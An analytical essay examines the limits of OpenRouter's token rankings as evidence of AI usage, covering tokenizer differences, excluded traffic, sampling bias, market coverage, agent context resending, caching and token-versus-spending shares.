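# The limits of OpenRouter data as evidence of how large language models are used

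## What does OpenRouter measure, and who relies on its figures?

OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of large language models through a single connection. Alex Atallah, its chief executive, and Louis Vichy founded the company in 2023, according to Contrary Research. Because customers' requests pass through its servers, OpenRouter can count how much text each model takes in and produces, and it publishes the totals as rankings. Little comparable data is public. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) note in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for model access, that most AI laboratories publish research only on their own data, which makes it hard to compare different developers' models.

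The volumes are large and have grown quickly. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, puts the platform's traffic at 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026. A year earlier the weekly figure was 7.18 trillion, so traffic grew about 29-fold. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which the industry counts and prices model usage.)

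OpenRouter counts the tokens that pass through its own servers, but people often cite the count to support claims about AI use as a whole. *State of AI*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports that the fastest-growing behavior on OpenRouter is models working through long sequences of steps, and concludes from this that AI is moving on from the static chat interface. Yet the count leaves out ChatGPT and other consumer chat products, so it cannot show whether people are chatting less. OpenRouter states in the notes beneath its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) that the figures cover the platform's own traffic, not the whole market or usage on a model provider's own API.

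### From an app to a model and back

An API (application programming interface) lets a program send requests to a model, whereas a person might type them in a chat window. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers each run a first-party API for their own models. Some developers also publish a model's trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Many hosting companies compete to run these open-weight models, and Demirer and colleagues found that more than 20 providers were serving some of them by late 2025. A router such as OpenRouter receives requests and passes them on to the first-party APIs and the hosting companies.

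Suppose a coding assistant sends OpenRouter a request for an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The request contains the prompt and the model's name. OpenRouter chooses among the companies that host the model. It used to send most traffic to the cheapest one, but now it also considers speed and reliability. If the chosen company returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to the next one. The host runs the model and returns the answer, along with the number of tokens it processed. OpenRouter uses that number to calculate the price, which it deducts from credits the customer bought in advance. By default, OpenRouter logs the time, the model and the token counts, but not the prompt or the answer.

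The rankings add up prompt tokens (the model's input) and completion tokens (its output). If a prompt contains 3,000 tokens and the response contains 500, the model's total rises by 3,500. The model's hidden reasoning counts as output.

OpenRouter's figures have the advantage of coming from its billing system. Customers pay by the same token counts, so they have a reason to notice mistakes. The figures also don't rely on people remembering or guessing which models they used, as a survey would.

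Token counts are an inconsistent measure of usage across models because each developer's models split text into tokens differently. OpenRouter's *Data API*, the documentation for downloading the rankings, explains that the counts come from each provider's own tokenizer, the program that splits the text. If one tokenizer splits a paragraph into 100 tokens and another splits it into 130, the second model is credited with 30% more usage for the same paragraph. OpenRouter therefore warns against comparing token counts directly across providers. A narrow lead of one company's model over another's may come from the tokenizers alone. Following a single model from week to week mostly avoids this problem.

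### The public rankings and their rules

"Share on OpenRouter" can refer to several different quantities, because the company publishes several series in different units.

| Series | What it compares | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Top models | Individual models | Tokens |
| Market share | Model developers | Text requests |
| Top models by task | Models within one kind of task | Money spent |
| Top apps | Apps that identify themselves | Tokens |
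| Category and language rankings | Models within one subject or language | Tokens, estimated from a sample |
| Task classifications | Kinds of task | Shares of sampled requests and of tokens |

A request can contain anything from a one-line question to an entire codebase, so a developer's share of requests may differ greatly from its share of tokens. Anyone quoting a percentage should say which of the two it measures.

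The model rankings cover the last day, seven days or 30 days. The chart on the website names the ten leading models and groups the rest as "Others". The downloadable version goes back to January 1, 2025, and names the top 50 models for each day, with one row for all the others. OpenRouter describes that row as only a rough indication of volume, since it adds together tokens from many different tokenizers.

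OpenRouter's figures include free usage. It lists the free and paid versions of a model separately, so the model's full total is the sum of the two entries. In the listing with data through September 15, 2026, the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked ninth, with 3.41 trillion tokens.

Before calculating its totals, OpenRouter removes requests that a user or app keeps private. According to the download documentation, the exclusions cover private models, private endpoints and "zero-data-retention" traffic, which goes to providers that do not routinely store prompts or responses. Customers with strict confidentiality rules are the most likely to insist on zero data retention.

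It is less clear whether the rankings count "bring your own key" (BYOK) traffic, where a customer sends requests through OpenRouter but uses an account held directly with a model provider, which bills the usage. The measurement notes under the rankings list exclusions but do not mention BYOK. OpenRouter also states in its privacy documentation that it stores metadata for each request, such as token counts and response times, and uses this for its rankings. BYOK tokens therefore probably count, though OpenRouter has not said so explicitly.

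Whether OpenRouter counts bring-your-own-key (BYOK) tokens in its totals affects how to read its growth figures. *October 2025 BYOK platform fee update* (2025) announced that every customer would get a million BYOK requests a month without a fee. The allowance for pay-as-you-go customers is now $25,000 of usage a month at list prices. A company that already bought directly from OpenAI could respond by sending the same requests through OpenRouter. If BYOK tokens count, OpenRouter's total would then rise even though the company was using no more AI than before.

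According to OpenRouter's current documentation, the rankings count all customers' tokens, apart from the private traffic described above, whether or not they accept a 1% discount. The discount is for customers who let OpenRouter use the content of their prompts and answers to improve its product, a setting that is off by default. Demirer and colleagues instead write that apps and developers receive the discount for allowing OpenRouter to use their calls in the rankings, which would limit the rankings to customers who accepted it. The terms may have been different when they consulted them in 2025.

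According to OpenRouter's *App attribution*, an app appears in the app rankings only if its developer includes the app's web address in a header (a line of identifying information) on its requests. A developer can also register a new app as hidden. The rankings therefore cover only apps whose developers chose to make them visible, and only the usage that goes through OpenRouter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ranked second in September 2026 with 791 billion tokens, but those tokens came only from people who had connected the tool to OpenRouter. It is unclear from the documentation whether hiding an app also removes its tokens from the model rankings.

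### How OpenRouter sorts prompts into categories

Token counts do not show what people use the models for. To find that out, OpenRouter has to look at some of the text. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and a16z, gives the fullest account of how it does so.

OpenRouter drew a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses. It sent no more than the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt to a Google Cloud text classifier, which returned one or more subject labels from a fixed list, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Labels that scored below 0.5 were discarded. The researchers then grouped the remaining labels into broad categories such as programming, roleplay, translation and education, and left a residual category, "Others", out of most of their analyses.

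A thousand characters is fewer than 200 words of English. Coding agents and roleplay apps often begin each request with standing instructions much longer than that, in which case the classifier processes only the instructions and not the user's question. That may be enough to tell programming from roleplay, but it is a poor basis for finer distinctions. The categories are also somewhat arbitrary. The PDF of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues puts adult content under roleplay, while the web edition lists it as a separate category.

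According to the PDF, OpenRouter classified prompts only from users who had opted in and received discounted pricing in return. The web edition lacks that passage. But OpenRouter now states in its privacy documentation that it also categorizes prompts from customers who have not opted in, and stores those results anonymously. Either the practice changed after the study or the PDF described it wrongly.

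If the PDF is right, the category figures have selection bias, because they come from a random sample of consenting users rather than of all users. Suppose hobbyists send a quarter of all prompts and half of them opt in for the discount, while companies send the rest and only 5% of them opt in. Hobbyists' prompts would then make up about 77% of the sample. More data would not correct this. One prompt in 400, out of billions, is still millions of prompts, so the error from chance would already be tiny. Sampling all users' prompts at the same rate, as the current policy might allow, would remove this form of bias.

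OpenRouter has since added a second classification, which sorts usage by task, such as code generation or web search. It is also based on a sample, and OpenRouter publishes the results only as shares. These exclude traffic the classifier could not label, so a figure of 45% for code would mean 45% of labeled traffic. For the older category and language rankings, OpenRouter scales up a sample to estimate weekly totals, but it treats the main model rankings as exact counts.

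### The State of AI study

Many people know OpenRouter's data only through this study, published in December 2025, which covers more than 100 trillion tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues worked from metadata on billions of exchanges. They had no access to the text of prompts or answers, and relied entirely on labels OpenRouter's classifier had already assigned to identify subject matter. Most of their analyses of models and prices cover November 3, 2024, to November 30, 2025. Consistent labels became available only in May 2025, so the findings on categories cover roughly half a year.

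The researchers count a model as Chinese if an organization in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong developed it. They locate users by the billing location of each account, reasoning that internet addresses are often imprecise or anonymized. They concede that shared accounts and companies operating in several regions make this method less accurate. The account also often belongs to the developer of an app, whose users may live anywhere. If a company in California runs a language-learning app whose users are mostly in Brazil, the method assigns all of their usage to the United States. The study's finding that over half of usage originates outside the United States is therefore best read as describing where the paying accounts are.

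The study describes the platform as a "representative lens" on how people use language models in general. None of the procedures above tests that claim, because they all start from traffic on OpenRouter.

### Who uses the data, and who has a stake in it

OpenRouter keeps a list of institutions that have used its figures. According to OpenRouter, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, used request counts to gauge how widely a model had spread, citing 97.5 million requests within four weeks. The Brookings Institution cited the State of AI study in a report on AI sovereignty, Reuters used market shares derived from OpenRouter to describe competition between developers, and the network equipment maker Cisco cited the rankings in a white paper on infrastructure. Investors also use the figures. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, takes the frequent changes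 in which open model leads on OpenRouter as a sign that developers are increasingly willing to use such models in production.

Economists make the most demanding use of OpenRouter's data. Demirer and colleagues collected its pages by web scraping and from the Internet Archive to build a daily record of prices and usage for each model. They used this record to estimate, among other things, how strongly demand responds when a host cuts its price. They also compared many of their findings with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which few other users of the data can do.

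OpenRouter has a financial interest in being the place people look to for usage figures. It charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits, so it earns more if the attention brings in developers. The research firm Sacra reports that a16z and another venture capital firm, Menlo Ventures, led the $40 million fundraising that OpenRouter completed in June 2025. The State of AI study, which describes the importance of OpenRouter's data, appeared six months later with two authors from a16z and three from OpenRouter, including Atallah.

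This is little reason to doubt the token counts, which customers check against their bills, but it is a better reason to be cautious about which charts the authors chose and how far they generalized from them. The economists also have ties, though to other companies. Two of the four work at Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to language models through their clouds.

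## Which users and uses are missing or over-represented?

Most AI use never passes through OpenRouter. The missing use involves a different mix of models, so its absence distorts each model's share as well as the totals.

The most obvious gap in OpenRouter data is consumer chat apps. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users of AI chat assistants, gives a rough idea of which companies' usage is missing. Two-thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 48% had used Google's Gemini, compared with about 25% each for Claude and DeepSeek. The sample is small and the figures are for people, not tokens, but they suggest that leaving out chat apps understates the use of OpenAI's models most and Google's second most.

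Businesses can also bypass OpenRouter. Organizations worried about security often contract directly with the developers of closed models (those whose parameters are kept private), as Nagle and Yue note in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). Others buy through a cloud platform. Microsoft's Azure sells OpenAI's models, and Amazon's and Google's clouds sell Anthropic's. According to public figures that Demirer and colleagues cite, Azure's model service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter handled all year. Because OpenRouter's data excludes direct and cloud purchases, it understates the use of closed models, above all those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

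OpenRouter data understates some leading developers more than others. By Nagle and Yue's revenue estimates for the ten largest developers on OpenRouter, Anthropic took about 62% of spending in the week of September 14, 2025, and OpenAI about 8%. Menlo Ventures' survey of businesses put Anthropic at 40% and OpenAI at 27% for 2025, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), a paper that compiles enterprise surveys. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has reason to welcome a high figure for Anthropic, but its figure is still far below OpenRouter's. The leaders' combined shares are much closer, at 88–89% of enterprise spending for the top three laboratories in the surveys and about 90% for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on OpenRouter that week.

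Coding tools with their own contracts are another gap in the data. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes that Cursor, a popular coding tool, either does not use OpenRouter or does not disclose that it does. If Cursor's traffic is missing, OpenRouter's data understate the use of the models its users prefer, and cannot show which models those are. Claude Code's direct traffic goes mostly to Anthropic's models, so its absence lowers Anthropic's share on OpenRouter. The platform's heavy use for programming raises that share, since Aubakirova and colleagues found that Anthropic received more than 60% of programming spending for most of the period they studied.

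### Models on people's own machines

OpenRouter doesn't record the use of open-weight models that people run on their own laptops or company servers. Its data therefore understates the use of open-weight models, especially small ones, because they need the least hardware to run.

OpenRouter's data omit models that people run on their own hardware, which led to a dispute over one of the State of AI study's findings. Aubakirova and colleagues defined small models as those with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and found that their share of open-weight tokens was falling. They suggested that the era of small models dominating open-source AI might be over. Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, objected in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that developers design such models to run on ordinary consumer hardware, with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. It thinks people very likely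 use them widely in this way for on-device translation, summarization and processing private data.

The PDF of the study also states that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, and that their total use may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell. So there is little dispute about what the data can show. But Mozilla.ai gives no usage figures either, and its objection doesn't establish that use of small models is growing. It also uses the same post to promote its own product, any-llm-platform, which records local usage for people who send their requests through Mozilla.ai's software, also a self-selected group.

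Download counts offer another way to look for this hidden use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, relies mainly on download counts from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and uses OpenRouter as a secondary source. Download counts include people who run a model privately, but they don't measure how much those people use it. A model downloaded once might handle a million requests or none. The report also misses some local activity because its count of modified models excludes copies that people have repackaged to run on their own computers.

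It is unclear whether OpenRouter data overstates or understates the use of open-weight models. Nagle and Yue think it probably overstates it, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to try alternatives to the big closed developers. They find that these customers use open models less than price and benchmark scores would predict, and argue that the gap must be wider in the market at large. Their view is plausible for models that people buy through an API. Whether the data overstates open models' share of all use depends on how much people run them privately, which nobody has measured.

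### How much of the market does OpenRouter cover?

Nagle and Yue describe OpenRouter as just under 1% of the market for inference (running trained models to produce answers). No one publishes the size of that market, so they compared OpenRouter with three outside figures from 2025.

| Outside figure | Period | Total | Amount on OpenRouter | OpenRouter's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed by Google | May–June | 1,460 trillion | 6.2 trillion | 0.43% |
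| OpenAI's API revenue | May–June | $0.3 billion | $1 million | 0.30% |
| Menlo Ventures' estimate of the API market | January–June | $8.6 billion | $91 million | 1.06% |

The first two rows each concern one developer. The Google row divides the tokens that Google's models handled on OpenRouter by all the tokens Google reported. Google's total includes more than API use, so the row understates OpenRouter's share of API use. The OpenAI row assumes that a fifth of OpenAI's revenue came from its API. Nagle and Yue prefer Menlo's estimate, which covers API spending specifically and draws on a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies.

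However, the $91 million in that row is probably too high. It is exactly half of $182 million, an annual figure that they extrapolated from $49 million of spending over 14 weeks in the summer. A total of $91 million would mean that customers spent about $500,000 a day on average from January to June. Fradkin estimated daily spending at about $85,000 in January 2025 and just over $200,000 in April. Those estimates leave out reasoning tokens, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

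The full-year numbers give a lower share. Nagle and Yue project a 2025 market of $35.1 billion if spending grew exponentially, which would make OpenRouter's $182 million about 0.5% of it. If spending grew linearly, the market would be $21.2 billion and the share about 0.9%. OpenRouter's share of API spending in 2025 was therefore probably between 0.5% and 1%.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), a finance study that uses OpenRouter data, gives a more recent and higher estimate of about 2% of the world's tokens. OpenRouter was handling about 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026, while Google alone reported 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion). Allowing for other large companies, the study estimated a world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion, which puts OpenRouter's share between 1.4% and 2%. This estimate compares tokens of every kind, while the earlier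 one compares spending on APIs, so the two don't show that OpenRouter's share had doubled since 2025.

By late November 2026 OpenRouter was processing 210 trillion tokens a week, or about 900 trillion a month, which is nine times the May rate. Its share of world use would still be 2% only if the world were processing 45 quadrillion tokens a month, six to nine times the May estimate. If world use had only doubled, OpenRouter's share would be between 6% and 9%. The share may well have risen a great deal, but calculating it reliably would require world totals for November.

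### Why size does not cure bias

Selection bias can distort the token totals as well as the sampled prompts, however many tokens there are. Suppose that a platform handles 1% of the market, and that a group of models has 60% of the tokens there but 10% everywhere else. The group's true share is:

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 10% = 0.6% + 9.9% = 10.5%

Treating the platform's 60% as the market's share would overstate that share almost sixfold, even if the platform had counted all its tokens correctly. Higher coverage reduces the error, but slowly. If the platform handled 10% of the market, the true share in this example would be 15%.

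The 60% alone is almost no evidence of these models' share of the whole market. That share could be anywhere from 0.6%, if nobody elsewhere used them, to 99.6%, if everybody elsewhere used only them. Narrowing the range requires information about the other 99%.

Some conclusions depend much more than others on the size of the market outside OpenRouter. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), a student thesis at New York University, Lisk estimates how customers respond to prices. The method requires a figure for the total market, which Lisk assumes is twice the size of OpenRouter. On that assumption, a 1% price rise reduces demand for a product by about 0.78%. If the total market is instead 1.5 times OpenRouter's size, the reduction is about 1.10%. Lisk also finds that customers switch among open models, or among closed ones, about 15 times as readily as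 they switch between the two groups. This result barely changes with the assumed market size because it compares products on the platform with one another.

### Developers, coding and roleplay

OpenRouter's main customers are developers who build AI apps for phones and websites. Demirer and colleagues say this makes its users disproportionately young and startup-oriented. Borri and colleagues, who had anonymized records for individual accounts, also think the data probably over-represent developers and sophisticated users.

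In the data that Demirer and colleagues collected up to December 2025, programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens, and roleplay and technology for about 15% each. The researchers doubt that AI use in the wider economy has a similar mix of tasks. The percentages are approximate because they come from OpenRouter's automated subject labels, but modest labeling errors would not change the overall pattern.

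Programming makes up a larger share of tokens than of requests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, since they often include large amounts of existing code. At that ratio, a category with half the tokens would have only 20–25% of the requests.

The mix of uses has also changed quickly. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. Such a shift can make a model seem more popular even if no one has switched to it. For example, if a model had a steady 40% of programming tokens and 5% of all others, its overall share would rise from about 9% to more than 22%.

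Roleplay is the larger distortion for open-weight models, making up about 52% of their tokens in the State of AI study. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models appeal to roleplay users partly because they tend to have fewer content filters. They liken the pattern to what one might expect from enthusiasts and independent developers. A high token share for an open-weight model may therefore be weak evidence that a bank or a hospital would choose it.

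They also say that hobbyists are very sensitive to cost and favor cheaper models. If so, OpenRouter data make cheap models look more popular than they are among large companies. The claim about hobbyists is a reasonable guess, but the data they describe don't label anyone as a hobbyist. Across all models, they found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. That weak relationship doesn't refute the guess, because expensive models are often better and the comparison doesn't adjust for quality.

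### Do most apps use several models?

Aubakirova and colleagues say developers increasingly favor a "multi-model stack", in which open and closed models complement each other. OpenRouter makes such combinations easy, so its customers are the people most likely to try them, but the evidence is incomplete even for these customers.

Fradkin found in April 2025 that apps commonly used several models, but showed this for only four popular ones: the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, and SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, which are for chat and fictional characters. Each sent substantial traffic to more than one model. But an app can have thousands of users with different preferences. If half of them always use Claude and half always use Gemini, the app will appear to combine two models even though no individual user does.

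Borri and colleagues looked at accounts instead of apps. They report that the average account used more than five models, and that 70% of accounts used at least two providers. But these figures appear to cover January 2024 to April 2026, and the study counts each version of a model as a separate model. A customer who used one version of Claude at a time and upgraded four times would count as using five models.

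Neither study shows what share of apps use several models at the same time. Those that do may account for many of the tokens, because they include some of the biggest apps. One of these, Cline, used about 315 billion tokens in one week of April 2025.

Azure's monthly records show that the share of its customers using a single model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than 50% in mid-2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. But most customers with several models still put more than 90% of their usage through one of them, which suggests that they were mainly experimenting. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* seems to conflict with this, reporting that 81% of large companies surveyed had three or more model families in use as of January 2026. The figures differ partly because the survey counts models that companies were only testing, while the Azure records miss any models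 a company bought elsewhere.

### The comparison with Azure

The Azure records are the best available check on OpenRouter's data because they cover actual usage by a different kind of customer. Demirer and colleagues had daily token counts for each firm and model from July 2023 to June 2025, along with each firm's industry. They expect Azure's customers to include more established companies than OpenRouter's.

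Several broad findings hold on both OpenRouter and Azure. Most usage goes to models that score well below the best available on benchmarks. The leading model varies by task on OpenRouter and by industry on Azure. New releases sometimes draw users from existing models, but not always.

However, the Azure records cannot confirm OpenRouter's market shares. Azure's closed models in this period came mainly from OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI's were widely used. Azure did not sell Google's Gemini, and it added Anthropic's models only after the records end in June 2025. OpenAI's dominance on Azure therefore reflects what Microsoft offered as well as what customers wanted. The records also end two months before xAI's rapid rise on OpenRouter, so they cannot show whether established companies adopted xAI's models as quickly.

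The Azure records also do not test the study's estimates of how demand responds when a host changes its price, which come from OpenRouter alone. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating the shares they report as representative of the global market.

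## How do free models, heavy apps and cheap tokens change the shares?

Even if OpenRouter's customers were typical of all AI users, its token shares would need careful interpretation. They count free and expensive tokens equally, and they count text in full each time a program resends it.

### Free and unnamed models

xAI offered its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 for free for part of 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues therefore left xAI out of their chart of programming use, although its usage had been substantial. The chart shows Anthropic with more than 60% of programming for most of the period, but this is a share of everything except xAI. If xAI handled a fifth of the total, 60% of the rest would be 48% of the whole. It is also unclear whether the chart shows shares of spending, as described in the text, or of requests, as described in the caption. Free use inflates a share of requests but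 not a share of spending, so leaving xAI out makes more sense if the chart shows requests.

Free tokens may be mostly extra usage. Demirer and colleagues found that Grok Code Fast 1 did not immediately draw usage away from other models when it arrived. Extra usage lowers every other model's share even if those models lose no customers. If a model has 3 trillion of a platform's 10 trillion tokens and a free model adds 2 trillion, the first model's share falls from 30% to 25%.

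But free use can be a sign of real demand. Grok Code Fast 1 still ranked first in a separate chart of reasoning models, where Aubakirova and colleagues excluded the free launch access. The free access may have helped win paying customers. The most direct test is to compare a model's daily tokens just before and after its free period ends. Anyone can do this with OpenRouter's downloadable rankings, as long as the model stays in the top 50.

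Demirer and colleagues exclude free requests "where appropriate" and warn that some measurement error may remain. Borri and colleagues say every observation in their data is a paid request.

Developers also sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under a false name before they release it. For example, "Optimus Alpha" was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Demirer and colleagues include its tokens in their totals but treat the two names as separate models. Counting them separately understates the use of GPT-4.1 and makes turnover look faster than it was, because a model appears to lose all its users when its test ends. During the test, readers of the rankings could not tell that those tokens belonged to OpenAI.

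### How one app can move the rankings

OpenRouter advertises more than 250,000 apps, but a few of them use trillions of tokens. Among the apps that choose to be listed, the largest in March 2026 was OpenClaw, an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps), with 13.7 trillion tokens. The coding agent Kilo Code followed with 4.98 trillion, then BlackboxAI with 1.62 trillion and Claude Code with 1.57 trillion.

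OpenClaw used 4.97 trillion tokens in one week that month, 71% more than the week before. Figures in Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis of the public rankings, imply that the whole platform averaged about 19 trillion tokens a week in the four weeks to mid-April. OpenClaw therefore probably accounted for about a quarter of the traffic.

OpenClaw's 71% rise amounted to about 2.1 trillion extra tokens. By Codesota's figures, DeepSeek ranked seventh among developers, with an average of 1.2 trillion tokens a week, and Google ranked first with 2.5 trillion. If all of those extra tokens had gone to DeepSeek, it would have moved to first place, even if nobody outside the app had changed what they used.

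Most apps depend on one model. Borri and colleagues found that only 35.8% of apps used two or more models in April 2026, the latest month of their data. The largest apps often let their users choose, which spreads the effect of their growth across models. But if most users keep the model an app suggests, changing that suggestion could move a large volume of tokens overnight. OpenRouter lists the 20 apps that use each model most, so readers can check whether a model's rise comes mainly from one app.

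The order of the apps can also change quickly. According to RoboRhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw's OpenRouter Top Spot* (2026), Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, passed OpenClaw on May 10, 2026, with 224 billion tokens a day against 186 billion. Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* (2026) gives figures of 629 billion and 154 billion for May 26. Hermes Agent gained 405 billion tokens a day between those dates while OpenClaw lost 32 billion, so users leaving OpenClaw can explain only a small part of the rise. OpenRouter was processing about 100 trillion tokens a month in May, so Hermes Agent was by then using about a fifth of the platform's tokens.

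RoboRhythms also gives 9.17 trillion tokens as OpenClaw's all-time total. That can't be right, because OpenRouter had already listed it at 13.7 trillion in March, and an all-time total cannot fall. The figure must cover only a recent period.

Individual models' token totals now swing even more. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with data through December 7, 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks first with 77.8 trillion tokens a week, down 28%. That is a drop of about 30 trillion tokens, more than twice the second-place model's weekly use. Nobody can tell from the totals alone whether a few apps or thousands of customers caused the drop.

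### Why agents use so many tokens

Language models do not remember earlier requests. At each step of a task, an agent therefore has to send the model its standing instructions and everything that has happened so far. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, describe the input at step N as:

input at step N = standing instructions + all earlier inputs and outputs + new input

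Suppose an agent's instructions take up 10,000 tokens, and each step adds 900 tokens of new input, such as the contents of a file, and 100 tokens of output. After 20 steps, the task contains 30,000 tokens of distinct text. But the agent has sent the instructions 20 times and the early steps almost as often, so OpenRouter would count about 410,000 tokens. For a 40-step task, it would count 1.22 million, about three times as many.

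Ding and colleagues measured this by modifying Cline to record its requests. They gave it tasks that ranged from looking up the time to finding and summarizing a news article. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average task used about 166,000 tokens, of which only 1% were output. With DeepSeek V3 the average was 78,000, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash it was 877,000. The comparison is rough because the models did not complete the same number of tasks. Even so, it shows that a model can gain token share by needing more tokens for similar work.

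Long inputs also dominate OpenRouter's ordinary traffic. In data from February to May 2025, Ding and colleagues found that the median model produced about 11 output tokens per 100 input tokens. But in public collections of chatbot conversations, answers were longer than prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt on OpenRouter had grown from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and that coding requests routinely exceeded 20,000. By April 2026, according to Borri and colleagues, requests in which the model called an outside tool made up 52% of all tokens.

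To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, providers can store the results for the unchanged beginning of a prompt in a cache and reuse them at the next step. Demirer and colleagues note that providers charge far less for reading these cached tokens than for processing new ones. Cached tokens are still prompt tokens, however, and Borri and colleagues include them in their totals. By the end of their data, these made up roughly two-fifths to one-half of all tokens.

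Caching can reverse a ranking. If one model handles 10 trillion tokens, 80% of them cached, and another handles 6 trillion with no caching, the first ranks higher on total tokens. It ranks lower if only newly processed tokens are counted, with 2 trillion against the other's 6 trillion. There is a case for counting cached tokens, since the model uses that text to produce its answer, but they are a poor measure of computing work or revenue.

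### Comparing tokens with money

The brokerage CLSA estimated that Chinese models handled about 65% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2026 but received only 30% of the spending, according to 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of its research. US models had 31% of the tokens and 70% of the spending. Dividing a group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its average price relative to the whole platform's:

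Chinese models: 30 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.46

US models: 70 ÷ 31 ≈ 2.26

Chinese price relative to US price: 0.46 ÷ 2.26 ≈ 0.20

Customers therefore paid about 80% less per token for Chinese models than for American ones, which matches CLSA's estimate of the discount. The figure would be 77% if every non-Chinese token were counted as American. CLSA's shares for January 2026 imply a discount of about 81%, so the relative price barely changed while the Chinese share of tokens roughly tripled.

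The 80% is a difference in average payments, not in the price of equivalent models. The average falls if customers choose smaller models, if more of their tokens are cached, or if the token share includes free usage. Among models with similar benchmark scores, Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones.

Borri and colleagues found a similar gap between open-weight and closed models. In the week of April 13, 2026, open-weight models had 48.4% of tokens and 15.3% of spending, which implies that their tokens cost about 81% less on average than those of closed models. Because these are paid requests, free usage shouldn't explain the gap.

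Estimates of spending are less reliable when they come from list prices. Codesota multiplied each developer's tokens by an average price derived from OpenRouter's catalogue, and concluded that Anthropic had 12.3% of tokens but 46.3% of spending in spring 2026. The spending figure is probably too high, because it assumes that Anthropic's customers paid an average of $7.95 per million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens for input and $25 for output, so output would have to make up about 15% of its tokens to reach that average. Ding and colleagues found an output share of about 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and discounts for cached tokens would lower the average further.

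The choice of measure also affects how fast OpenRouter appears to be growing. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens rose 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026. Spending rose 7.6-fold, because the average price fell by 83%. In the latest four-week comparison, tokens grew by 39% while spending hardly grew.

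### Is the market becoming more concentrated?

Token and dollar measures can even show opposite trends. Borri and colleagues report that between the first week of 2024 and mid-April 2026, concentration among model developers rose by 72% measured in dollars but fell by 26% measured in tokens.

They use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Customers' spending became concentrated among fewer developers, and the index in dollars rose from 1,996 to 3,436, equivalent to going from five equal companies to about three. Their token use spread among more developers, and the index in tokens fell from 1,509 to 1,117, equivalent to going from about seven equal companies to nine.

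The rise in dollar concentration does not seem to have lasted. CLSA put Anthropic at 28% of spending in late September 2026, OpenAI at 27%, the Chinese developer Zhipu at 10.5% and DeepSeek at 7.1%, with Moonshot and Tencent at 3.9% each. Those shares give a concentration index between about 1,700 and 2,100, depending on how the remaining fifth of spending was divided. If the two sets of figures are comparable, concentration had returned to roughly its early 2024 level.

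### What each measure counts

Borri and colleagues argue that token shares overstate the economic weight of open-weight models roughly threefold. That is true if economic weight means revenue, but spending is an imperfect measure of use because it also depends on price. If a company moves a job from a closed model to an open-weight model of similar quality at a tenth of the price, it gets the same work done, but its spending on that job falls by 90%. Competition among hosts keeps the prices of open-weight models low, so their share of spending can be small even when customers find them very useful.

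Prices also change often enough to move spend shares by themselves. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 changes in list prices in the 90 days to November 19, 2026. Of these, 97% were on open-weight models, and the median change was 21%. If a model has 10% of spending and its price halves, its spend share drops to about 5.3% if usage stays the same. Many price changes are temporary. In November, about half returned a model to a price it had had within the previous 30 days, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026).

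Requests and accounts are the other two common measures. The table gives the open-weight share for the week of April 13, 2026, wherever Borri and colleagues report it.

| Measure | What it counts | What can inflate it | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that models take in and produce | Resent and cached text, free access | 48.4% |
| Requests | Separate calls to a model | Agents that split a task into many steps | 45.2% |
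| Accounts | Customers who used a model at least once | Brief trials | Not reported |
| Dollars | What customers paid | High prices | 15.3% |

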